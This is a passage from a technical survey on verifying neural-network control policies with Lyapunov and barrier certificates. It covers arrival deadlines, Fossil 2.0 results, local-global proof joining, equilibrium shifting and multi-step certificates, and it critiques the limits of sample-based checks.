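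The final set is this large because X_G contains 0.05, which jumps to 0.4. But a trajectory that starts at least 0.1 from the goal never visits 0.05. For starts between 0.1 and 1 from the goal, the engineer can choose the goal set 0.079 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.1, which excludes the states closest to the goal. V can equal |x| for |x| ≥ 0.08 and rise steeply as |x| falls below 0.08, so that it exceeds c wherever |x| < 0.079. The states with 0.079 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.215 then form an invariant set, because g maps them to distances between 0.08 and 0.2144. This nearly halves the guaranteed distance without changing the policy.

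### How late the arrival may be

A minimum decrease also gives a deadline. In discrete time, let m be the lowest value of V. V starts at or below c and falls by at least γ at every step outside X_G, so the state arrives after at most

(c − m)/γ steps.

For x⁺ = g(x) with V(x) = |x|, X_G = [−0.1, 0.1] and starting points within distance 1 of the origin, this formula gives a bound of (1 − 0)/0.02 = 50 steps. The true maximum is 11. The bound is loose because the formula, like the time limit for an ultimate bound, uses the smallest decrease for every step, and |x| falls by 0.2 on the first step from 1 but by only 0.02 near 0.1.

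The slack disappears if V(x) is the logarithm of |x| or of 0.08, whichever is larger. Outside radius 0.1, each step multiplies |x| by exactly 0.8, so V falls by 0.223. V is at most 0 on the initial states and its lowest value is −2.526, so the formula gives 11.3. The number of steps is an integer, so the bound is 11, which is the exact answer.

In published experiments the bound is often far weaker, because researchers choose γ to make the check pass rather than to give a useful deadline. Edwards and colleagues call the choice of γ arbitrary. Mandal and colleagues use γ = 10⁻⁷ in their spacecraft-docking experiment, so the bound allows ten million steps for each unit of difference between c and m. In simulation, controllers of about the same size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

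The value of γ means little without the range of V, since multiplying V by 1,000 also multiplies γ by 1,000 and leaves the deadline unchanged. An engineer who needs a useful deadline can keep V and use the verifier to find the largest γ that still passes. If the deadline is still too loose, a different V may help, as the logarithm did.

A single deadline for all initial states also limits what such certificates can prove. As with the ultimate bound, no certificate with a fixed minimum decrease can prove that x⁺ = g(x) eventually stays within 0.208 of the goal for all starts in [−1, 1]. Such a certificate must either use a larger final set or exclude the starts near the goal.

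### Results from Fossil 2.0

*Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes a program that searches for these certificates automatically. It trains V, and B where needed, as small neural networks on sample states. An SMT solver then looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and trains again. A successful run proves that the conditions hold at every state in the region, but the program may run out of rounds without an answer.

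Their case study is an inverted pendulum that has to satisfy reach-avoid-remain. All the sets are square boxes around the upright position at rest:

| Set | Range of angle and angular velocity |
|---|---|
| Safe set X_S | ±3 |
| Initial set X_I | ±2 |
| Final set X_F | ±0.2 |
| Goal set X_G | ±0.1 |

Fossil took 50 seconds to find V, B and a linear controller that together satisfy the conditions. The plant is easier than a real pendulum because one of its two control inputs changes the angle directly, while a motor at the pivot can only change the angular velocity. Fossil could also adjust the controller until a proof existed, which is impossible when the weights are frozen.

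The companion paper by Edwards and colleagues reports twelve benchmarks for the three requirements, with ten runs each. Every system has two or three state variables. Each time below is the average over the successful runs of one benchmark.

| Requirement | Benchmarks | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-while-avoid | 5 | 80–100% | 1.4–16 s |
| Reach-and-stay-while-avoid | 5 | 100% | 0.7–27 s |
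| Reach-avoid-remain | 2 | 100% | 25–27 s |

In six of the twelve benchmarks, Fossil searched for the controller and the certificate together. This allowed it to use a training term that rewards the controller for moving the state toward the origin, which would not be possible with a fixed policy. On these six benchmarks, 96.67% of runs succeeded with the term and 80% without it.

In the other six benchmarks, Fossil did not have to find a controller. For one of them, Edwards and colleagues supplied a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that minimizes a quadratic cost. Fossil proved reach-and-stay-while-avoid for it in 4.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 seconds on an otherwise identical benchmark where it could choose its own controller. The method therefore works for a given closed loop, but none of the twelve benchmarks includes a previously trained neural policy.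 Fossil 2.0 also handles discrete time only for stability and safety, so a sampled policy would need the discrete-time conditions and another tool.

These certificates avoid the vanishing margin at the goal because they don't require V to decrease there. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate say they need to exclude a small region around the origin only when they use the solver dReal to search for Lyapunov functions.

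### When a certificate exists

If Fossil finds no certificate, the requirement may still hold, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A *converse theorem* addresses this by showing that a certificate exists whenever the requirement holds.

For reach-while-avoid in discrete time, a simple construction gives a certificate if all initial states arrive within N steps. Let V(x) be the number of steps until the state first reaches X_G, or N + 1 if this number exceeds N or the trajectory meets an unsafe state on the way. Outside X_G, V then falls by exactly 1 per step wherever V ≤ N, so all the conditions hold and the deadline is exact. But this V jumps between whole numbers, so the usual neural networks, which are continuous, cannot represent it exactly. Constructing V also requires knowing how long every trajectory takes.

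Smooth certificates are harder to guarantee. In *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2020) prove that one smooth function can certify that a system converges to a target while avoiding unsafe states, on the entire set of initial states for which this is true. They extend the result to reaching a set and staying there, but the extension is weaker and its proof relies on robustness. They show by example that no stronger statement is possible.

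The loop ẋ = x(0.01 − x²) shows why robustness matters. If it starts in [−0.05, 0.05], it stays in [−0.1, 0.1], so reach-and-stay-while-avoid holds with X_F = [−0.1, 0.1]. But no function satisfies the certificate conditions, because they require V to decrease at the boundary points ±0.1, where ẋ = 0. The property is also fragile, since any constant outward push moves the resting point beyond 0.1. Enlarging X_F to [−0.11, 0.11] makes V(x) = x² − 0.5 a certificate.

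As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems prove that a function exists but do not construct it. For a fixed policy that meets its specification with some margin, they give a reason to keep searching after a failed attempt. They do not establish how large a network must be to represent the function or how long the search will take.

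## Keeping exact convergence by moving the equilibrium or changing the policy near the goal

Under all the guarantees so far, the state eventually enters a residual set and stays there, but none of them limits what the state does inside that set. An engineer who insists on exact convergence can object that the steady error, oscillation and wear occur there.

Two policies for the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u can both drive the state toward the residual set |x| ≤ 0.1 but behave differently there. The first policy, u = −0.7x + 0.05, gives the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05. The state settles at 0.1, where the policy applies a constant action of −0.02. The second policy, u = −1.2x − c(2x), where c limits values to [−0.1, 0.1], gives the closed loop x⁺ = −c(2x). From every nonzero start, the state ends up alternating between 0.1 and −0.1, and the action between −0.22 and 0.22.

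With V(x) = |x| and an excluded ball of radius 0.11, the same checks prove an ultimate bound of 0.11 for both policies. But changing one number removes the first policy's error, while the second policy reverses its actuator at every step indefinitely. On a real machine, these reversals can waste energy, as the quadrotor experiment in the first section showed, and wear out parts. A proof of exact convergence would rule out the second policy's behavior and, for a continuous policy, would also show that the action settles to a constant.

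### Certifying the equilibrium that the policy has

No one can prove that x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05 converges to zero, because a state at zero moves to 0.05. The proof for 0.1 takes one line. With V(x) = |x − 0.1|, the next value is

|0.5x + 0.05 − 0.1| = 0.5|x − 0.1|.

V is zero at 0.1, positive elsewhere, and halves at every step, so 0.1 is asymptotically stable from every starting point. Ten steps reduce the distance to it by a factor of more than 1,000.

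For a general policy, one first solves F(x̄, π(x̄)) = x̄ for the equilibrium x̄ and writes the state as x = x̄ + x̃, where x̃ is the deviation. The Lyapunov conditions then become V(0) = 0, V(x̃) > 0 for x̃ ≠ 0, and

V(F(x̄ + x̃, π(x̄ + x̃)) − x̄) − V(x̃) < 0 for x̃ ≠ 0.

Stability proofs usually shift coordinates so that the goal is at zero, and *PolarNet* (2026) also assumes this for its single-minimum Lyapunov networks. The shift loses no generality if it moves the policy's actual equilibrium to zero, but if it moves the designer's intended equilibrium there, the proof fails for any policy whose actual equilibrium is offset from the intended one.

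A computer usually finds x̄ only approximately. If the center of V in the example is off by 10⁻⁷, the decrease condition fails at some states within 10⁻⁷ of that center, so the check must again exclude a tiny ball.

Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, give a condition for linear plants x⁺ = Ax + Bu that avoids this problem. Let zᵢ be the input of the network's i-th hidden unit and ηᵢ its output, and let a tilde mark the deviation from the value at equilibrium. The biases are the same at every state, so they cancel in the deviations, and only the activation functions are still nonlinear. When the input of a ReLU changes by z̃ᵢ, its output changes by between 0 and z̃ᵢ, so

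η̃ᵢ(z̃ᵢ − η̃ᵢ) ≥ 0.

A program then fixes a ρ < 1 and looks for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative weights λᵢ such that, for all x̃ and η̃,

(x̃⁺)ᵀP x̃⁺ − ρ² x̃ᵀP x̃ + 2 Σ λᵢ η̃ᵢ(z̃ᵢ − η̃ᵢ) ≤ 0.

The problem is convex when the controller's weights are fixed. The sum is never negative for the real network, so V(x̃) = x̃ᵀPx̃ falls to at most ρ² times its previous value at each step, and the state converges exponentially to x̄.

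The inequality contains neither the biases nor x̄. The same calculation applies to the difference between any two trajectories, so a solution to the inequality shows that all trajectories approach one another and that the loop has exactly one equilibrium. This requirement is strict, since a policy that converges can still fail it by temporarily driving some pairs of states apart.

The certificate is also global, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui point out that this does not suit an unstable plant with hard limits on the action. If |u| ≤ 1 in the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, no policy can return a state with |x| > 5 to the origin. For such a plant, the engineer must separately verify a bounded region of starting states.

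A shifted certificate leaves the steady error in place, so someone still has to decide whether 0.1 is close enough to the goal. It also requires a stable equilibrium. The second policy above has only one equilibrium, at zero, where the slope of the closed loop is −2, so nearby states move away. The running example x⁺ = g(x) has three equilibria, all of which repel nearby states. Neither policy has a stable equilibrium that the engineer could use as the new target.

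### Joining a local proof to an outer certificate

A proof by hand can cover the region near a stable goal where the solver fails, as the first section explained. In discrete time, if the matrix A of the linear approximation at the goal passes the eigenvalue test, the equation AᵀPA − P = −Q has a positive definite solution P for any positive definite Q, and V(x) = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function near the goal. In continuous time, the eigenvalues must have negative real parts and the equation is AᵀP + PA = −Q. Dawson and colleagues note that standard numerical packages solve it.

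The eigenvalues show that trajectories converge from some neighborhood of the goal, but not how large that neighborhood is. Finding its size requires a bound on the error of the linear approximation. Suppose a loop with one state variable is x⁺ = 0.8x + r(x), with |r(x)| ≤ 2x². Then |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + 2x², which is less than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < 0.1. Every trajectory that comes within 0.1 of the goal therefore converges to it.

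Let L be a set for which such a local proof guarantees convergence, and let E be a set that every trajectory enters according to an outer certificate. The two proofs join if

E ⊆ L.

In the example, an outer check with an excluded ball of radius 0.05 meets this condition. With a radius of 0.15, neither proof covers the states between 0.1 and 0.15, and a trajectory could circulate there forever.

The outer proof only has to show that the state enters E once, because the local proof covers what happens afterwards. A reach-while-avoid certificate with L as its goal set is therefore enough. With an ultimate-boundedness certificate, E can be the excluded ball itself instead of the larger set given by the ultimate bound. The exit condition is then unnecessary, even in discrete time.

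Markolf and Stursberg (2021), in *Stability Analysis for State Feedback Control Systems Established as Neural Networks*, combine the two kinds of proof in continuous time. They compute the exact derivative of a tanh network at the goal, obtain V from the linear approximation, and use interval arithmetic to check where V falls. Because this check too can fail very close to the goal, they use two nested invariant sets, I₁ inside I₂, and prove that if V falls everywhere between them, every trajectory from I₂ enters I₁ in finite time and stays there.

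Their linearization theorem proves convergence from some neighborhood of the goal but doesn't give the neighborhood's size. Proving that every trajectory from I₂ converges exactly would also require showing that I₁ lies inside such a neighborhood of known size.

For a ReLU network and a linear plant, the size of the local region L can be computed directly from the weights. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, use the fact that no unit switches on or off within some polytope around the goal. The policy there is exactly u = Kx + b, so there is no approximation error to bound. They require that b = 0 and that the eigenvalues of A + BK have absolute value below 1. L is then an invariant set inside the polytope where the linear feedback respects the state and action limits.

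Their outer proof uses a mixed-integer program and needs no Lyapunov function. The program computes a set that contains every state the policy can reach from the initial set in exactly k steps, and the proof is complete if this set lies inside L. In an example with two state variables and a network of ten hidden units, six steps were enough.

The polytope must contain the goal in its interior. Karg and Lucia remark that a network without biases always satisfies b = 0. But every first-layer unit in such a network switches at the goal, so the policy can have a different slope on each side. If the closed loop maps x to 0.5x for x ≥ 0 and to 8x for x < 0, the right-hand piece passes the test with an eigenvalue of 0.5, yet every negative start moves away from the goal. The eigenvalue test must then be replaced by a check that covers all the pieces meeting at the goal.

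### Small changes to a trained network

A local stability proof requires the goal to be an equilibrium, but a trained network usually places the equilibrium slightly away from the goal. Markolf and Stursberg correct this after training by recomputing the bias of the output layer. In one of their three examples, the bias changed from 1.5865 to 1.5860. By the linear approximation, the system would have come to rest about 0.0004 from the goal without the correction. After the correction, both eigenvalues of the linearized system had a real part of about −1.14, so the goal was exponentially stable.

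Similarly, subtracting 0.05 from the output of the policy −0.7x + 0.05 gives x⁺ = 0.5x, which converges to zero. This works because the original loop already had a slope of 0.5, whose magnitude is below 1.

Karg and Lucia also correct the slope. They compute a linear-quadratic regulator for the plant and look for the smallest change to the network's last layer that makes the policy equal to this regulator around the goal. Finding this change is a convex problem and requires no retraining, but a solution exists only if the hidden units that are active near the goal carry enough information about the state. In their example, the trajectories of the original and modified networks were almost identical, but only the modified network brought the system exactly to the goal.

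An engineer can also let the controller remove an unknown offset while it runs. *Proportional-integral* control adds up past errors and includes the sum in the action. In the offset example, let z⁺ = z + x and subtract 0.1z from the action:

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.05 − 0.1z.

At an equilibrium, z no longer changes, which is possible only if x = 0. The eigenvalues have absolute value 0.77, so the state converges to zero while z settles at 0.5. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) develops neural controllers of this kind for a class of nonlinear systems. It assumes as many inputs as outputs, because with fewer inputs the controller could not bring every output to its set point.

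### Networks built to hold the goal

A designer who has not yet trained the policy can make the goal an equilibrium from the beginning. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, define the policy as

π(x) = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x\*) + u\*),

where φ is a neural network, x\* is the goal, u\* is the action that holds the system there, and clamp keeps the action within its limits. At x = x\* the two network terms cancel and the policy returns u\*, whatever the weights are.

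They build the certificate in a similar way:

V(x) = φ_V(x) − φ_V(x\*) + ‖R(x − x\*)‖₁.

The difference between the first two terms is zero at the goal, but a ReLU network is usually linear near the goal, so the difference becomes negative on one side. The last term uses a matrix R with full column rank, so it is positive everywhere except at the goal and can outweigh the negative difference.

Dai and colleagues train the policy and V together. A mixed-integer program then maximizes V(x⁺) − V(x) + εV(x) over a region, with ε > 0. The expression is always zero at the goal, so the proof succeeds if the maximum is exactly zero. The check can therefore include the goal, although a floating-point solver can confirm the zero only up to its tolerance. Dai and colleagues obtained certified controllers for an inverted pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions, using a neural network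 to model each plant.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* keeps this form of the policy and extends it to systems whose full state the controller cannot measure. A second network estimates the state, and its correction is zero whenever the estimate agrees with the measurement. The goal state with a correct estimate is therefore also an equilibrium by construction. The verifier prioritizes splitting boxes at the goal, where the margin is zero.

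Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use the same architectures but train directly on the bounds that the verifier will later compute. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, this enlarged the certified region by a factor of 16 when the controller had full state measurements and 164 when it did not.

These gains come from training the weights and the certificate together. The formula for π only adds a constant to the output before the clamp when it is applied to a finished policy. This fixes the offset example, but it does not change x⁺ = g(x), because the policy there already returns zero at the goal, so the slope of that loop at the goal remains 8.

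### Handing over to a linear controller

The policy in the running example has to change near the goal. If the linear controller u = −0.4x takes over whenever |x| ≤ 0.1, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.8x everywhere and converges exactly. The trained policy still chooses every action when |x| > 0.1.

The handover radius must satisfy the same overlap condition as a local proof. If the linear controller takes over only within 0.05 of the goal, it never acts on a trajectory that starts farther away, because g keeps all those trajectories at least 0.08 from the goal. They continue to move irregularly, even though the repaired loop is asymptotically stable at the goal.

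With several state variables, the linear controller may move the state out of a ball-shaped handover region before bringing it closer to the goal, and the trained policy then takes over again. Using a sublevel set of the linear controller's Lyapunov function as the handover region avoids this, because the state cannot leave the set while the linear controller acts.

All these repairs change the policy that the engineer was asked to certify. A handover changes actions only inside the chosen region, so inequalities already checked outside it still hold. A new output bias or last layer changes actions throughout the state space, even if most trajectories look the same, so the engineer has to repeat the whole verification. An outside auditor assessing a policy already in use may not be able to make even a one-line repair.

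### When the weaker guarantee is necessary

When the closed loop is continuous, a trajectory can converge only to an equilibrium, so the engineer can hope to prove exact convergence only to the equilibria in the residual set. If one of them passes the eigenvalue test, trajectories that start close enough converge to it exactly. Stating only convergence to the residual set then lets the engineer skip a local proof. That weaker guarantee may be all the application needs, but presenting it as the strongest that could be proved about the policy would be misleading.

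If every equilibrium there has an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1, none is asymptotically stable, so a weaker guarantee is necessary unless the weights change. This is true of the running example and of the policy that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1.

For some plants, changing the weights cannot produce exact convergence. Holding the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u at x = 1 takes an action of −0.2, which no policy can apply if the actuator is limited to ±0.1. Dai and colleagues also note that their method fails for systems such as a unicycle, which no locally Lipschitz controller can stabilize. Ordinary ReLU and tanh networks are locally Lipschitz, so retraining one would not help either. For such systems, an engineer has to either accept a residual set or use a different kind of controller.

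## Does the certificate value have to fall at every step?

A pendulum with a weak motor cannot rise straight to the upright position. It has to swing back and forth to build momentum, so its distance from the goal grows and shrinks several times on the way. A Lyapunov function for a policy that does this must still fall at every step, so one is hard to find. Long and colleagues therefore let the function's value rise temporarily, as long as it falls on average over several steps.

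Letting the certificate value rise temporarily can make a certificate easier to find, but its sublevel sets are no longer guaranteed to be invariant. The relaxed condition does not make more policies provably stable, because every asymptotically stable closed loop already has an ordinary Lyapunov function, even if nobody knows a formula for it.

### A weighted average over the next M steps

Let x₁, …, x_M be the M states that follow x in the closed loop. A *generalized Lyapunov function* V is continuous, zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and for every x ≠ 0 it satisfies

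(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x) V(xᵢ) < V(x).

The weights σᵢ(x) are nonnegative, average at least 1, and may differ from state to state. When M = 1 and σ₁ = 1, the condition is the ordinary decrease condition. If all the weight is on the last step, the condition involves only the current value of V and its value after M steps.

To prove convergence, we start at a state x. The weighted average of V over the M later states is less than V(x), so at least one of those states must have a value below V(x). We select the state with the lowest value and repeat the argument from there. V falls from each selected state to the next, and the argument from the first section shows that these values tend to zero. Successive selected states are at most M steps apart, so by continuity the states between them also approach the goal.

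Stability requires a limit on how far the state can move from the goal between selected states. If one step multiplies the distance from the goal by at most L ≥ 1, then M − 1 steps multiply it by at most Lᴹ⁻¹. The published proof also assumes that each selected state is at least as close to the goal as the one before. This does not follow from the decrease in V, because the state can move farther from the goal while V decreases if the level curves of V are elongated. The theorem still holds, because some sublevel set of V lies inside the ball of radius ε/Lᴹ⁻¹, and every selected state stays in that set if the first one does.

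### Convergence without an invariant disc

A linear map with two state variables shows what the weaker condition permits:

(x₁, x₂) → (2x₂, 0.3x₁).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of the state. Two steps take it to (0.6x₁, 0.6x₂), which is 60% of its original distance from the goal. With V(x) = ‖x‖, M = 2 and all the weight on the second step, V is therefore a generalized Lyapunov function. But a trajectory that starts at (0, 1) goes

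(0, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 0.6) → (1.2, 0) → (0, 0.36) → …

The unit disc is a sublevel set of V, and the first step takes the state to twice its radius. If there is a wall at distance 1.5, the system hits it on its way to the goal. An engineer who treats the sublevel set as a safe region, as one can with an ordinary Lyapunov function, would miss this collision.

When the weights are constant and add up to M, one can construct an ordinary Lyapunov function from the generalized one:

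W(x) = V(x) + c₁V(x₁) + … + c_{M−1}V(x_{M−1}), with cᵢ = (σᵢ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M.

In one step, W changes by (1/M) Σ σᵢV(xᵢ) − V(x), which is negative, so W falls at every step. Its sublevel sets are therefore invariant as long as they lie inside the region where the condition holds.

For the linear map with weights 0.5 and 1.5, this gives W(x) = ‖x‖ + 0.75‖x⁺‖, where x⁺ is the next state. W is 2.5 at (0, 1) and 2.45 at (2, 0). The smallest sublevel set of W that contains the unit disc extends to distance 2.04 from the origin, so it includes the excursion to distance 2.

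Long and colleagues propose a similar sum, but with coefficients 1, β, β², … for a small β. For this map and these weights, their rule requires β < 0.25. The sum then rises from 1 + 2β at (0, 1) to 2 + 0.6β at (2, 0), so it is not a Lyapunov function. The coefficients cᵢ avoid this problem and also work when some of the constant weights are zero.

A multi-step certificate with constant weights is thus a one-step certificate whose formula includes a simulation of the policy. V can be simple because the simulation accounts for the complicated motion.

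### Barriers that allow a bounded escape

The same relaxation works for proofs that the state never enters an unsafe set. The 2019 work on ε-stability proposed a second type of ε-barrier for this purpose. As before, B is positive at every unsafe state. For a chosen time T, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ −ε at every initial state.
- From every state with B(x) ≤ −ε, the state after time T satisfies B ≤ −ε′, for some ε′ > ε.
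- Between those two times, B never exceeds −ε\*, for some ε\* with 0 < ε\* ≤ ε.

The set {B ≤ −ε} need not be invariant. The state may leave it but is back in it at time T, and the same argument then applies to the next period. The third condition alone would not be enough, because the state could end each period a little farther out than the last.

The definition is for continuous time, but the same argument works in discrete time. For the linear map, take T = 2 steps and B(x) = ‖x‖ − 2.1, with ε = 1.1, ε′ = 1.5 and ε\* = 0.1. The three sets are discs of radius 1, 0.6 and 2. Every trajectory that starts in the unit disc therefore stays within distance 2 of the origin forever, though it may leave the unit disc.

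*t-Barrier Certificates* (2018) adapts k-induction, a method from program verification, to continuous time. Ordinary induction proves that a property holds at the next step if it holds now, while k-induction lets one assume that it has held for the last k steps. For the linear map, the property ‖x‖ ≤ 2 fails ordinary induction because (0, 2) satisfies it and moves to (4, 0). It passes with k = 2 because the distance after two steps is 60% of the original. One also has to check that the property holds for the first two states, which it does for any start in the unit disc.

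In continuous time, a t-barrier proof requires computing trajectories that start on the barrier and run for a limited period, so it can remain tractable when the set of initial states is large. Unlike the 2019 condition, which limits how far the state goes, a t-barrier limits the time the state spends outside the barrier.

Requiring a return at one fixed time T can be too strict for a trained policy. Consider the loop x⁺ = g(x) from the first section and the interval [−0.208, 0.208]. A state that jumps out lands at most 0.4 from the goal and returns within three more steps. But a trajectory that starts at 0.05/8ᵀ⁻¹ is at 0.4 after T steps, so the second condition fails for every T. A rule that accepts a return at any time within four steps succeeds, but it must still allow excursions to 0.4, the radius of the smallest nontrivial symmetric invariant interval.

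### From a value function to a certificate

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms produce a candidate for V along with the policy. Their *value function* J(x) estimates the total future cost from state x, with a cost k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If ℓ(x) is the cost of the current step, an exact value function satisfies J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(x⁺), and therefore

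J(x⁺) − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ(x))/γ.

Without discounting (γ = 1), J falls wherever the current cost is positive, but with γ = 0.99 it rises wherever the current cost is less than 1% of J.

Long and colleagues examine the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u² per step and discount factor γ. Each γ has an optimal linear policy, and the state converges to zero under that policy exactly when γ > 1/3. If γ is too small, future errors have too little weight for the optimal policy to apply enough control.

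A one-step test published in 2017 adds a quadratic term to J and proves convergence only for γ > 0.8090. The generalized condition, with two steps and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, lowers this limit to 0.6229, and a larger M brings it closer to 1/3.

In Long and colleagues' example, the optimal policy gives a loop of the form x⁺ = Fx, and V(x) = x² falls at every step whenever |F| < 1, which is true for every γ > 1/3. They present the gap between 0.8090 and 1/3 as a limitation of classical Lyapunov analysis, but it comes from the 2017 test, which never computes F. The example is good evidence that extra steps can make a conservative test less conservative, but it does not show that a one-step decrease is too strict a requirement.

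### Five trained policies

The study's main experiment applies the method to finished policies and leaves their weights alone. A learned J is only approximate and may not be zero at the goal, so the certificate takes the form

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where φ is a small neural network that corrects J. A second network produces the weights σᵢ(x). The training program simulates M steps from sampled states and adjusts both networks to reduce violations of

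(1/M) Σ σᵢ(x) V(xᵢ) ≤ 0.98 V(x).

Training took about 40 minutes for a pendulum and four hours for a cart-pole, a cart that has to swing up a pole and stop at a given position. The pendulum's motor can produce only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. The policies came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD-MPC, which also learns a model of the plant.

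| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | SAC, TD-MPC |
| Steps M | 15 | 20 |
| Radius of the excluded ball | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Sampled test states | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Violations | 0 | 0 |

The PPO policy for the cart-pole is missing because it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states.

These tests cover the whole swing-up, whereas Long and colleagues report that earlier verified regions usually covered only a small neighborhood of the upright position. According to a summary of the conference version on the website Papernotes, Long and colleagues' trained networks put 30–38% of the weight on the last fifth of the horizon, compared with 20% under equal weighting. The learned condition therefore allows early rises in V more readily than late ones.

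### What zero violations can support

Long and colleagues state in their abstract that the method "successfully certifies the stability" of these policies. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they tested a finite sample of states and left out the ball around the goal.

If a fraction p of all states violates the condition, N independent samples miss every violation with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/N. With 95% confidence, the violating fraction is therefore below 0.03% for the pendulum and below 0.0003% for the cart-pole. These limits assume that the test states are independent of one another and of the training data, and they apply to the distribution the states were drawn from.

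Even if the condition fails in only a very small part of the state space, the failure can matter because every trajectory may end up there. Suppose the condition fails everywhere between 0.05 and 0.1 from the pendulum's goal. This ring makes up 0.023% of the state space, in which the angle covers a full turn and the angular velocity ranges from −8 to 8. A test with 10,000 uniform samples would miss the ring about one time in ten, even though the policy might circle inside it forever.

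Sampling the final states of long simulations would be much more likely to reveal this problem. To keep the samples independent, the engineer would take one state from each of many runs with random starts. The result would still be statistical evidence, not proof.

The theorem on generalized Lyapunov functions requires the inequality to hold at every state except the goal, but the test excludes a whole ball around the goal. A cart that stops 0.4 from its target with the pole upright is inside that ball, so the test would not detect the error. Sampling more states outside the ball would not fix this. Even a complete proof outside the ball would not establish asymptotic stability, as the first section showed for the one-step condition.

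The results are strong evidence that, in simulation, the five policies make progress toward the ball from nearly all states outside it. Showing where the state stays afterwards requires another check.

### Bounding the states in between

Suppose a verifier had proved the multi-step condition everywhere outside the excluded ball. The state could still travel far beyond the ball after reaching it. For example, let a loop follow the linear map (x₁, x₂) → (2x₂, 0.3x₁) outside a ball of radius 0.1, and let it send every nonzero state inside the ball to (0, 0.3). Outside the ball, the distance falls to 60% after two steps, or else the first step already enters the ball. The condition therefore holds there with M = 2 and V(x) = ‖x‖, if the weights may depend on the state. But a trajectory that starts at (0, 0.3) repeats the distances

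0.3, 0.6, 0.18, 0.36, 0.108, 0.216, 0.065

forever. Its largest distance is six times the radius of the ball.

To obtain a residual set, the engineer first needs the exit condition for ultimate bounds, which supplies a level ℓ such that V ≤ ℓ throughout the ball and one step after it. Let S be the set {V ≤ ℓ}. The verifier must then find a number r such that, for every x in S,

‖x‖ ≤ r and ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ r for i = 1, …, M − 1.

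This check must include trajectories that start inside the ball. The intermediate states must also remain in the region where the verifier has proved the multi-step condition, whether the trajectory starts in S or at any other initial state from which the engineer claims arrival.

From any state in S, the trajectory returns to S within M steps. If the state is in the ball, the next state is in S by the exit condition. If it is outside, one of the next M states has a lower value of V and is therefore in S. After the trajectory first reaches S, it is never more than M − 1 steps from its last visit to S, so it stays within distance r. In the example, ℓ = 0.3 and r = 0.6, which equals the largest distance in the cycle.

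The multi-step condition also gives only a loose bound on arrival time. With the factor 0.98 used in the experiment, some state within the next M steps has a V at least 2% lower than the current state's. Halving V can take 35 such reductions, or up to 525 steps when M = 15. The policies may be much faster in practice, but the condition does not guarantee it.

### The policies that a verifier did check

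A second part of the study does provide formal proofs for policies trained together with their certificates. Long and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN, with constant weights and M no larger than 3. For every state in a box with V(x) < ρ, the verifier checks that the weighted average is lower than V(x) by a fixed fraction and that the next M states remain in the box. If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in {V < ρ} converges to the goal, even though it may leave that set on the way.

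Larger values of M gave larger certified sets. The volumes are estimates from a million random points, averaged over ten trials:

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10%. Verification took longer because the program had to bound more intermediate states. According to the Papernotes summary, Long and colleagues' verification time for the pendulum rose from 11.7 to 39.2 seconds, and the quadrotor took more than 5,600 seconds with M = 3.

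The volumes measure different guarantees depending on M. With M = 1, the certified set is invariant, but with M = 3, a trajectory may leave it and pass through any part of the box before returning. The pendulum's box allows angles of up to 12 radians in either direction, almost two full turns. An engineer who needs a safe region would have to compare the volumes of invariant sets, such as sublevel sets of W.

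The program trains the policy together with V, so the policy also changes with M. The larger volumes could come from a better policy, a more permissive condition, or both. They do not show how much a larger M would increase the volume for a policy that is already trained.

Better training can also enlarge the certified region without relaxing the decrease condition. Li and colleagues, who extended α,β-CROWN to continuous time, report regions between 5 and 150,000 times larger than their baselines. Their systems and baselines differ from those in the table, so the factors are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the one-step condition was not the main obstacle.

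For a finished policy, a multi-step condition may still be the easiest way to find a certificate. Long and colleagues acknowledge that verifying neural policies together with learned weights and certificates remains computationally difficult. They also have no method for finding the smallest M that works for a given system.

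## How hard is each guarantee to verify for a fixed neural policy?

To verify a fixed policy π, an engineer has to find a certificate V and then check that it satisfies an inequality at every state x. Finding V is much harder than checking it. For many closed loops, a program can always finish the check, though it may take a long time, but no program can decide in every case whether a suitable V exists.

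### Checking a given certificate

Suppose the plant is linear and both the policy and V are ReLU networks. The verifier searches a box of states for a violation. If we fix which units are on, this search is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly. The full search is hard because there can be many on–off patterns. As Karg and Lucia point out, a network with k units has at most 2ᵏ of them, which is 1,024 for the ten units in their example and about 10³⁰ for two layers of 50.

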